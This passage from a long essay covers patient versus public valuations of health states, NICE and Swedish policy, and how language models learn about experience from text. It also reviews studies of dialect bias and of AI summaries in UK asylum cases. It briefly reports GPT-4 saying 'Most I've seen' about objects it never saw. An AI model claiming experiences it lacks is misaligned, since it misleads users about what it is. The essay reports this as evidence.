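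Some gaps are far larger than the average. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* puts the value of living with a progressing sarcoma, a kind of cancer, at 0.56 for patients and 0.30 for the public. But the patients' figure came from a questionnaire and the public's from a time trade-off, and the patients were drawn from a trial that recruited only people who had responded well to chemotherapy.

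With mental illness the gap can reverse. Brazier and colleagues report some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give lower values than the public, because they put more weight on mental than on physical impairments. That research used imagined states, but studies of people's own health have found a similar pattern. When 3,376 patients with eight different conditions rated their own health, anxiety and depression lowered the ratings more than the public's ratings of imagined states would suggest, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. Anxiety and depression also had the largest effect on people's ratings of their own health in large Swedish and Chinese surveys, although pain had the largest effect in a German sample.

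### The disability paradox

In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54 percent called their quality of life good or excellent, though most outsiders would have expected them to be miserable. The finding is easy to overstate, because nearly half of them did not. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox and concluded that, whether or not people were doing well, their quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships with others.

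Patients may say they are happy to keep their spirits up. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended getting around this problem by asking people how they feel at random moments, instead of asking them to judge their lives overall. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues did this for a week with 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people. They found no sign that the patients were less happy, though healthy people expected dialysis to make people less happy. This is good evidence that the patients' contentment was real. It doesn't show how bad dialysis is for them, because a person can be as happy as healthy people are and still be willing to give up several years of life to be off dialysis.

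### What changes when patients do the rating

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and people who have it value it at 0.7. One treatment cures the condition for ten years. Another doesn't change the condition but gives ten more years of life to someone who would otherwise die now.

| Treatment | QALYs gained, public's value | QALYs gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 |
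| Survival for ten years with the condition | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |

If each treatment costs £100,000, both cost £20,000 per QALY using the public's valuation. Using the patients' valuation, the cure costs about £33,000 per QALY and the life-saving treatment about £14,000. A health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would buy both treatments if it used the public's valuation, but only the life-saving one if it used the patients'. Patients' high ratings of their own lives therefore strengthen the case for keeping them alive but weaken the case for curing them.

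If a health service tried to avoid this by using the patients' value for survival and the public's for cures, keeping someone alive for ten years would be worth 7 and curing them for the same ten years another 5. The total of 12 would be more than the value of ten years of perfect health.

The invented gap of 0.2 is four times the average gap that Peeters and Stiggelbout found with time trade-off. A gap of 0.05 would make the cure worth 4.5 and survival 5.5, and would change fewer decisions.

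A similar change has just happened in England, although both sets of values came from the public. NICE's old value set used answers from the early 1990s. When researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with a new set, people's years of life generally counted for more. The cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by a median of 12 percent. For drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without lengthening life, it rose by a median of 59 percent. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026 and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines.

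### Whether adaptation is a bias

The simplest argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles that argue for using either patients' or the public's values, and many of them make this point. One article it quotes calls the public "the least authoritative group". Both sides also appeal to adaptation. Supporters of patients' values say that healthy people fail to foresee how well they would cope, while supporters of the public's values say that coping distorts what patients report.

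Both can be right, because adaptation covers several different changes. Helgesson and colleagues take their list from the philosopher Paul Menzel. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sports, and people get better with practice at using the abilities they still have. These changes make life better, and anyone who imagines paraplegia without them is mistaken. Other people become more stoical and stop wanting what they can no longer have. A man who no longer minds that he cannot leave the house has lost something, even if he reports being content. Amartya Sen makes a similar point about poverty when he says that people with little hope of improvement may train themselves to want less.

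Changed goals are harder to classify. If an illness leads someone to care less about her career and more about her friends, she may have discovered what matters or settled for what is left. As with Paul's transformative experiences, neither her old values nor her new ones are an obviously neutral basis for deciding which. But it would be unfair to discount only the patient's adjustment, because healthy people have also adapted to their limits. For example, nobody rates their own life at 0.6 because they can't expect to live to 200.

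Patients' ratings can also rise without any change in how they live or feel. An 80-year-old may call her health excellent because she compares herself with other 80-year-olds. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to mean "wheeling". He would have meant that he got around well, but researchers using the value set would have scored his answer as that of someone who could walk.

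Patients may also have forgotten what good health is like. In a time trade-off, a woman who has had arthritis for 30 years must compare her life with a shorter one in perfect health. Brazier and colleagues suggest that this may be as hard for her as imagining arthritis is for a healthy person. If she underestimates how good it would be to move without pain, she will offer to give up too few years, and her condition will look milder than it is.

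### What healthy people get wrong

Healthy people tend to picture becoming ill rather than living with an illness. When asked about blindness, they may think of the first weeks, when a person is frightened and keeps knocking things over, and give little thought to the years that follow. They also focus on what is in the description they are given. The description "unable to walk" leaves out music and grandchildren, which a person who cannot walk can still enjoy.

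The transition to blindness is a real harm, and a treatment that prevents blindness spares people that transition as well as the years afterwards. The public's mistake is to judge the whole period by its worst part. If the first six months of blindness were worth 0.2 and the rest of the ten years 0.7, the ten-year average would be 0.675, but someone thinking only of the first months would say 0.2.

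The public has a different claim to be heard. Taxpayers fund the health service and any of them may need it, so many economists think that their preferences should guide its spending. But this argument is about the public's authority to decide, not its knowledge of how bad illnesses are. Taxpayers also pay for bridges, and they can decide how many to build without voting on how much weight each one will hold. In the same way, the public could decide how much to spend on health and whether to favor the worst-off, while leaving patients to say how bad each illness is.

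Some writers add that patients have a vested interest in the result. This is a fair worry in principle, but it does not explain why patients, on average, rate their condition as milder than the public does. Patients who wanted the health service to buy a cure would do best to exaggerate how bad their condition was. Understating it would help only patients who wanted treatment to keep them alive.

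### England, Sweden and an informed public

NICE requires values that reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population, obtained by a method that makes people choose between alternatives. Patients helped shape the study behind the new value set, but its weights still come from the public.

TLV, the Swedish agency that decides which medicines the state subsidizes, used to prefer ratings by people in the condition to a public average, according to earlier advice quoted by Helgesson and colleagues. Its new general guidelines on subsidies and prices, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026 and do not repeat that preference. Quality-of-life values must still be based on what patients with the condition report about their own quality of life, either directly, for instance by time trade-off, or through a questionnaire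 such as the EQ-5D. A company that uses a questionnaire must state which value set it applied. The wording appears to allow a set built from the public's opinions, which would give patients the same role they have in England.

TLV does not seem to regard this as a change of policy. In its 2025 consultation on the new rules, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*, it said that its criteria for health economic evaluations would stay the same in substance. In its optional application template, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, TLV asks companies to justify their choice of questionnaire and value set, so it can still object to either.

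Brazier and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the public values health states after learning more about what patients experience. A healthy person might hear from people who have been blind for a month, a year and ten years before answering the time trade-off. This would correct the habit of imagining only the transition into a condition, while leaving the choice to the people who pay. It resembles Okin's version of the veil of ignorance, in which the chooser has to listen to people whose lives are very different.

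Whoever selects the accounts would have a lot of influence, because listeners who hear only from people who coped well will rate the condition as less bad than listeners who hear only from people who didn't. A fair selection would have to reflect how common each outcome is, including among people too ill or too unhappy to volunteer. The organizers would also have to decide whether to tell listeners that some patients cope by expecting less. The compromise therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about adaptation, but it does make people argue about it openly.

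### What patients' experience is evidence of

Valuing an illness means comparing life with it to life in perfect health, and patients are usually living only the first. They are the best source on what their days are like and which problems fade. They have less of an advantage in judging how much better perfect health would be, and questions such as the time trade-off require both kinds of knowledge at once. People who have recently fallen ill or recovered have experienced both states, but they have to rely on memory for one of them, and people remember distress poorly.

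The evidence on mental illness shows that patients don't always rate illness as milder than the public does. Outsiders seem to overestimate how much difficulty with walking matters and to underestimate how much depression does. An official therefore can't correct the public's values by raising them all a little without consulting patients. The value for walking difficulty has to go up and the value for depression has to go down, and nobody could have known this without asking people who had lived with these conditions. This supports Dougherty and colleagues' view that a judge can learn the value of an unfamiliar experience from other people, but it also shows how badly a judge may do by guessing.

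Evidence from experience is scarcest for the worst conditions. In the survey behind Sweden's experience-based value set, about 46,000 people described their own health, and fewer than 50 (0.1 percent) reported the most severe mobility problems. Very ill people often cannot complete such a survey, and researchers have ethical doubts about asking dying people to imagine trading years of life for perfect health. If those who do answer are doing better than those who can't, their answers will make the condition look milder than it is. The stroke patient could not have taken part, so any value for her condition would have to come from people who had recovered enough to answer or from people imagining it.

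## Learning experience from other people's accounts

Nobody can ask the stroke patient what her days are like, so anyone who judges her case has to rely partly on what other patients have said about theirs. An AI system that feels nothing would have to rely on such accounts in every case. How well it could judge depends on how much of an experience people can put into words. Some of the best evidence on this comes from people blind since birth, who have heard others talk about color all their lives but have never seen it.

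### What people born blind know about color

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and a group of sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and color. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two groups' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. When sorting by color, sighted people put pigs with flamingos and gorillas with crows, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

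Color was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are gray", they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This method loses some detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that both groups knew elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows.

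*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by the same laboratory. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs were more likely to share a color than two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects, which neither group could have seen. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, quite a few blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. Bedny concludes that conversation is better at teaching people why things have their colors than which colors they have.

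The blind participants' explanation for their answer about the polar bear made good sense and gave no sign that the answer was wrong. When judging harm, someone who had learned about pain only from other people might likewise explain very well why an injury hurts but be wrong about how much. Tests of moral understanding based on explanations, like those Hills proposes, could miss this kind of error.

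Blind people also have a lot of experience to draw on. They have peeled bananas and felt heat, and sighted friends can correct them. A model that has only read text has none of this, but it does surprisingly well on a similar task. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked people how many colors 60 objects were likely to have, from fairy tale books to painkillers. The average blind participant's estimates correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59, and the average sighted participant's at 0.72. A text-only version of GPT-4 reached 0.50 with both the blind and sighted groups. When asked why it gave an instruction manual so few colors, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. It presumably learned the phrase from sighted writers, so a model's claims about its own experience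 are poor evidence that it has had that experience.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Nobody finds it odd that blind people take sighted people's word for the color of bananas, but taking someone's word on a moral question seems different. In an example from a 2009 paper by Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she has good reason to trust, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking any further. The philosopher Sarah McGrath treats such cases as a puzzle. If some people know more than others about right and wrong, relying on them should be as sensible as relying on a weather forecaster, yet many people find it strange.

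Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with relying on moral testimony, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that relying on others damages a person's character, and that people should aim for moral understanding, which is more than knowledge. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the example of someone who knows a physics formula but not why it contains one constant instead of another. Eleanor, whose friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, is in a similar position. If her friend is right, she may know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't say why, and she would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating oysters is wrong too.

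*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that relying on a reliable source isn't bad even if testimony provides only knowledge. That seems right for the stroke patient, who needs a correct decision more than she needs a doctor who reached it unaided. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can also produce understanding if it is cooperative and the listener does not simply defer. For example, a former patient might answer a doctor's questions until the doctor can predict what else would have bothered him.

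Much of what a judge learns from patients is description rather than moral testimony. Hills's objection to moral testimony applies to a former patient's verdict that nobody should go through the treatment, but not to his report that he couldn't sleep for the first two weeks. A language model's training text contains both, along with many people's reasons for their verdicts. The objection is therefore much stronger against a model that repeats common verdicts than against one that uses reports to reach its own.

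*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* raises a different problem, that the abilities Hills looks for don't account for the importance of first-person experience. Someone might follow every step of an explanation of why humiliation is wrong and still understand its wrongness better after being humiliated.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that stories can supply some of what plain explanation leaves out. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argued that only a narrative can fittingly state certain truths about human life. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she recommended novels to judges and compared a novel's reader to Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Her main example there is Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which a teacher tells the schoolgirl Sissy Jupe that 500 out of 100,000 sea travelers drowned or burned to death and asks for the percentage. Sissy answers that the percentage is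 nothing to the relations and friends of the dead.

A language model has been trained on far more novels than any judge has read, and it can explain Sissy's answer. But novels also draw on feelings that readers already have, and a reader who has lost someone understands her answer without an explanation. If a model feels nothing, it can process a description of grief but won't have the response that the description is meant to produce. It could still learn from Sissy that a small percentage can hide a large loss, and take that into account when it compares treatments.

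### How text preserves the structure of an experience

A language model predicts text better if it has learned how experiences compare. Suppose a sentence begins "The kidney stone hurt even more than". A model that has learned which pains people usually rank below kidney stones is more likely to guess what comes next. People often write about what an experience resembled, what they did to avoid it and how long they took to get over it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that language is the compressed output of many minds, and that a powerful enough learner can recover from it much of the conceptual and causal structure behind human thought.

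Learning about an experience from other people's accounts is like drawing a map of an unfamiliar country from a table of the distances between its towns. The map can be quite accurate, but the distances don't show which way is north or what the towns look like. Written accounts of pain do show a direction, away from it, because people write that they want it to stop, but they may never convey what Mary learns when she burns her hand.

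Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested how closely GPT models' ratings of sensory similarity match people's. They described pairs of colors, sounds or tastes to the models in writing, using numerical codes for the colors, and asked how similar the two were on a scale from 0 to 1. Each request included three example ratings from people.

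| What the model compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people's ratings agreed with one another at only 0.46. Marjieh and colleagues could also reconstruct the color wheel from GPT-4's ratings of colors. However, four of the six tests concern hearing, so the set covers only three senses, and none of the tests concerns pain.

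The models also did best where the physical description has a fairly simple link to the experience. Two notes an octave apart sound alike, and one has exactly twice the frequency of the other, so a model can use basic music theory to calculate much of the answer. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and ratios. No comparable formula gives the taste of quinine, the sound of an oboe or the pain of a treatment, so the results for taste and timbre are probably a better guide than those for pitch to how well a model could compare pains.

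### Where models and people part

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models from OpenAI and Google. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting or calming a word is. Others were about how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell, or by moving a particular part of the body. For each model and question, the study tested whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models did in 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

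*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' ratings of words as pleasant or unpleasant closely matched people's. This is somewhat encouraging for judging harm, which depends more on knowing how unpleasant a burn is than on knowing which muscles people move when they get one. But comparing six weeks of pain with an earlier death is much harder than rating "burn" as unpleasant.

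Wu and colleagues also showed that developers can narrow the gap. They trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings of how they experience words through their senses and movements. The similarity between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers. But the model improved far less at rating words when the training material was presented as questions and answers instead of ratings. A hospital that trained a model on patients' pain scores could not assume that the model's treatment advice would also improve.

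Newer models still differ from people in what they associate with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever they associated with words such as "justice". People who did this task mentioned feelings and inner states much more often than the models did, while the models relied on words that commonly occur together. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas the estimated agreement between groups of people was 0.97. The original study of people used German words and the models received English translations, but a second experiment with different words gave much the same result. Larger models did not do reliably better.

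The same models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher. The models therefore had much of the information but did not produce it unless asked directly.

If the same is true of harms, models will be better at assessing harms when asked about them than at raising them unprompted. A system asked to review the stroke patient's treatment plan might discuss survival rates and side effects but not shame, even though it could answer sensibly if a nurse brought shame up. Listing associations with "justice" is very different from reviewing a treatment plan, so this needs testing on real cases. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the system go through a list of possible harms written by former patients.

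### Accounts from inside and outside a group

A text about blind people may come from a blind person or from someone imagining blindness, and often the reader can't tell which. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether this affects how models portray people. They told four models from mid-2023 to answer as a member of one of 16 American identity groups, with questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They then compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and some imagining another.

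For the question about life in America, the researchers used four models and six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. When models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One model's answer about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, began with "I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. A blind person could discuss immigration without mentioning their sight, but sighted people imagining blindness tend to focus on the blindness itself.

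Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Writers seldom announce their identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. When prompts used a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", the models' answers were usually closer to what Black participants said. This suggests that the models had learned something from members of the group, but that the label led them to repeat what outsiders say about the group.

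The models also made each group sound more uniform than it is. Their training rewards the most likely answer, which leaves out people who are unusual for their group. When models spoke as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignore their pronouns, while the human participants disagreed about pronouns and described more complicated situations. Making GPT-4's answers more random produced gibberish before the range of opinion matched that of the human participants. The stroke patient may not be typical, so a model could describe the average patient's wishes well and still be wrong about hers.

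Those models are old, but a study of newer ones found related problems. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models with downloadable weights rate how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. Without instructions about whose view to take, the models gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated people. Telling them to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move their ratings further from that group's, especially for offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues did not find this asymmetry in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers may therefore have introduced part of the problem after the initial training on text, in which case adding more accounts by minority writers to that text would not be enough to fix it.

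These experiments show that asking a model to play a patient is a poor way to learn what patients think. Asking it for a range of things patients have written, with the source of each, may be safer. Even then, a reader would have to check who wrote each one. Wang and colleagues note that relatives and caretakers of autistic people have often called for medical treatment, while autistic people have preferred accommodation and less stigma. A model that gave all these texts equal weight could easily report the relatives' view as that of autistic people.

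### What nobody wrote down

Hardly any first-person accounts exist from people in the stroke patient's condition. The best-known memoir of a comparable illness is Jean-Dominique Bauby's *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), which he dictated by blinking one eye after a stroke, but the patient in the example cannot signal at all. Most of what a model has read about people like her must come from doctors, relatives and the few patients who recovered enough to describe the condition.

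The written record has many gaps. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, and note that some cultures pass on their knowledge mainly by speech. Historians of American slavery face the problem too, because most enslaved people never had the chance to write. In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been enslaved, but many were children when slavery ended. Historians have also found that people were more guarded with white interviewers, so a model can learn from the transcripts only what people felt able to say.

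Some experiences are hard to describe even for people who can write. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued in *The Body in Pain* (1985) that severe pain destroys language, reducing a person to cries and groans. Sufferers often write about the pain later, and Ruttan and colleagues argue that by then they remember the feeling poorly. Other accounts are missing because the people who could have given them died. All first-hand accounts of being buried by an avalanche come from survivors, so readers learn little about the last hour of those who died. Animals leave no accounts, and nearly everything written about the lives of pigs comes from people who keep, study or eat them.

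Despite these gaps, models read an enormous amount. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A former patient has experienced one case of the treatment, and a doctor may hear about a few hundred. A model can draw on accounts by people who recovered quickly, people who regretted the treatment and people who refused it. It can therefore correct for the former patient's assumption that others will react as he did. For rare conditions, it may have read accounts by more patients than any specialist will meet.

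More accounts do not make up for missing ones, however. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a poll and predicted the wrong winner of the American presidential election, partly because its mailing lists favored people who owned telephones and cars. Another million replies from the same lists would not have corrected that bias. A model trained on ten more books by doctors about patients who can't speak may become more confident without learning what the patients would have said.

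To find out how much this matters, researchers could have a model estimate how bad various illnesses are, then compare its estimates with ratings by people who have them. Mobility problems and depression would be good test cases because the public tends to misjudge them in opposite directions. If the model made both mistakes, it would probably have learned the public's view of illness. The hospital would then have reason to collect patients' accounts before relying on the model, starting with people who had recently regained the ability to speak.

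## AI systems as judges of marginalized people's claims

Unlike the stroke patient, many people can say what is happening to them, but the doctor or official who hears them does not believe them or has no word for what they describe. An AI system might assess their claims more fairly, since it gains nothing by doubting them, or it might repeat the old prejudices in every case it handles, and researchers have found examples of both.

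### Epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as knowers. One is testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white woman in 1930s Alabama accuses Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape. Her bruises suggest a left-handed attacker, and Robinson cannot use his left arm, but the white jury takes her word over his and convicts him.

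Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Usually this is because people like them have had little say in shaping shared concepts. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only give "personal reasons" for leaving, and the state turned her down, though the official who refused her claim may have believed everything she said. Women who met to discuss her case and their own then came up with the term "sexual harassment".

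In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson used the term "testimonial smothering" for the way speakers censor themselves when they expect not to be understood. In one of her examples, a white woman in a library asks Cassandra Byers Harvin, who is Black, what she is working on. Harvin says it is about raising Black sons, and the woman asks how that is any different from raising white sons. Harvin pretends to be running late, so the woman never learns the answer or realizes that Harvin had one. Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, might also have done better to censor himself. He tells the court that he helped his white accuser because he felt sorry for her, and the prosecutor uses this against him because white people in the town will not accept a Black man's pity.

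Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend Fricker's account to systems that produce text and images. They distinguish four problems, each of which could affect someone making a claim:

- A model may repeat prejudices from its training text. For example, it might treat a woman's report of pain as exaggerated because many writers have done so.
- People may use AI to discredit others. Kay and colleagues mention a candidate for the US Congress who called the video of George Floyd's murder a deepfake. An official could dismiss a refugee's phone footage in the same way.
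- A model may lack the concepts to interpret an experience. The image generator Midjourney put broad American smiles on Native Americans and Japanese warriors in imaginary group selfies from past centuries.
- A system may work worse for some groups. African American users of voice-controlled devices had trouble getting them to respond unless they changed how they spoke, which is close to the self-censorship that Dotson describes.

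Kay and colleagues attribute the third problem to current models' lack of the bodily and cultural knowledge that people gain by living. That may be too pessimistic. The official who handled Wood's claim had a body and a culture and still could not classify her complaint. A language model would recognize it because the term she lacked is common in its training text. The model would have more trouble with experiences that nobody has named yet.

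Kay and colleagues also argue that when an algorithm discredits someone, people must be giving the algorithm more credibility than it deserves. A biased summary of a claim does little damage if the official distrusts it and goes back to what the claimant said. Some philosophers would say that a model cannot be prejudiced, because it has no attitudes. Whether or not the model is prejudiced, the claimant is refused and can hold the institution that chose the software responsible.

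### Dialect and credibility

A claimant's way of speaking can lower their credibility without anyone mentioning it. Sociolinguists study this by having listeners rate the same speaker in two dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature*. Without mentioning race, they gave 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, short texts in either African American English or standardized American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

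In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models favored conviction 68.7 percent of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standardized English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed murder, the models favored death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standardized English. These results provide little evidence of what a model would do with a full case file, because a real court would not try someone on a tweet alone and the study measured which word a model gave a higher probability, not a verdict reached through reasoning.

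Another finding by Hofmann and colleagues has held up better. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". But the adjectives these models linked most strongly to African American English were all negative, such as "aggressive" and "rude". GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, gave mostly negative adjectives in both tests. The feedback apparently removed the prejudice that raters could see but left the prejudice against the dialect.

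These models are now obsolete, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 confrontational messages, each written in both dialects with the same content.

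| Question about the text or its writer | Change in "yes" answers for African American English (percentage points) | Models showing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message credible? | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
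| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The result in the first row may partly reflect convention, since a model could be predicting how an employer would perceive the text. The fall in credibility is harder to justify, because the two versions made the same claims. But it is less consistent, since five of the 19 models did not show it, and it rests on only 15 pairs of texts. Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, so they may not sound much like real speech. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

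When Törnberg varied the person's name instead of the dialect, the hiring bias reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names when the texts were otherwise identical. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for. A government department that tested its software only with names like Tyrone and Emily could conclude that the software favored minorities and miss any bias against their dialects.

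Some officials have to compare people's accounts, such as a tenant's and a landlord's. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English. The bias against African American English was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately, although this did not hold consistently for other versions of one of the models. Training a model to give both tweets the same score reduced the bias on some traits, but less reliably in direct comparisons. A developer who tested the retrained model on only one text at a time might therefore miss bias that remains when it compares texts.

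Models can respond similarly to other dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) studied models' judgments about housing across dialects, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. It found modest bias linked to both race and a dialect's prestige.

Part of the cause may be how developers choose and score text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters used to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, and evidence that models trained on raters' preferences often give the dialect lower scores. The resulting language model is therefore trained on less of the dialect and learns not to associate it with good answers.

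People share AI models' bias against speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker used the dialect. Replacing a human judge with a model might therefore leave a claimant no worse off. Choosing between them would require knowing how good human judges are.

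### Asylum and the luck of the draw

People seeking asylum often have little evidence except their own account, so the outcome depends heavily on whether an official believes them. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reports that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Differences between the cases could hardly explain so large a gap.

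Software that treated like cases alike would be a great improvement on this in one respect. But if it rated speakers of Nigerian Pidgin as slightly less credible than other people, it would do so in every case, and running the case again would not help. An applicant who gets a harsh judge can hope for a different one on appeal. On the other hand, researchers can give a model the same story in two dialects a thousand times and measure the difference, which they can't do with the judges in Miami because the judges would remember the story.

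Britain has started using AI at an earlier stage, to summarize what applicants say. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot of a tool that condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week phases in 2024, officials with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average. A quality check on a sample of decisions found no difference between the groups.

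That last result offers limited reassurance, because specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested decisions made with the better summaries. It also had too few cases to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of applicants differently. Only 26 of the officials who used the tool answered the survey, and 23 percent of them, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries.

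The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Its specialists then checked 203 summaries produced by July, and 22 percent failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again. The 22 percent can't be compared directly with the pilot's 9 percent, because the standards differed. The sample also covered only about 0.3 percent of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months. But unlike in the pilot, nobody was removing bad summaries from the rest before officials read them.

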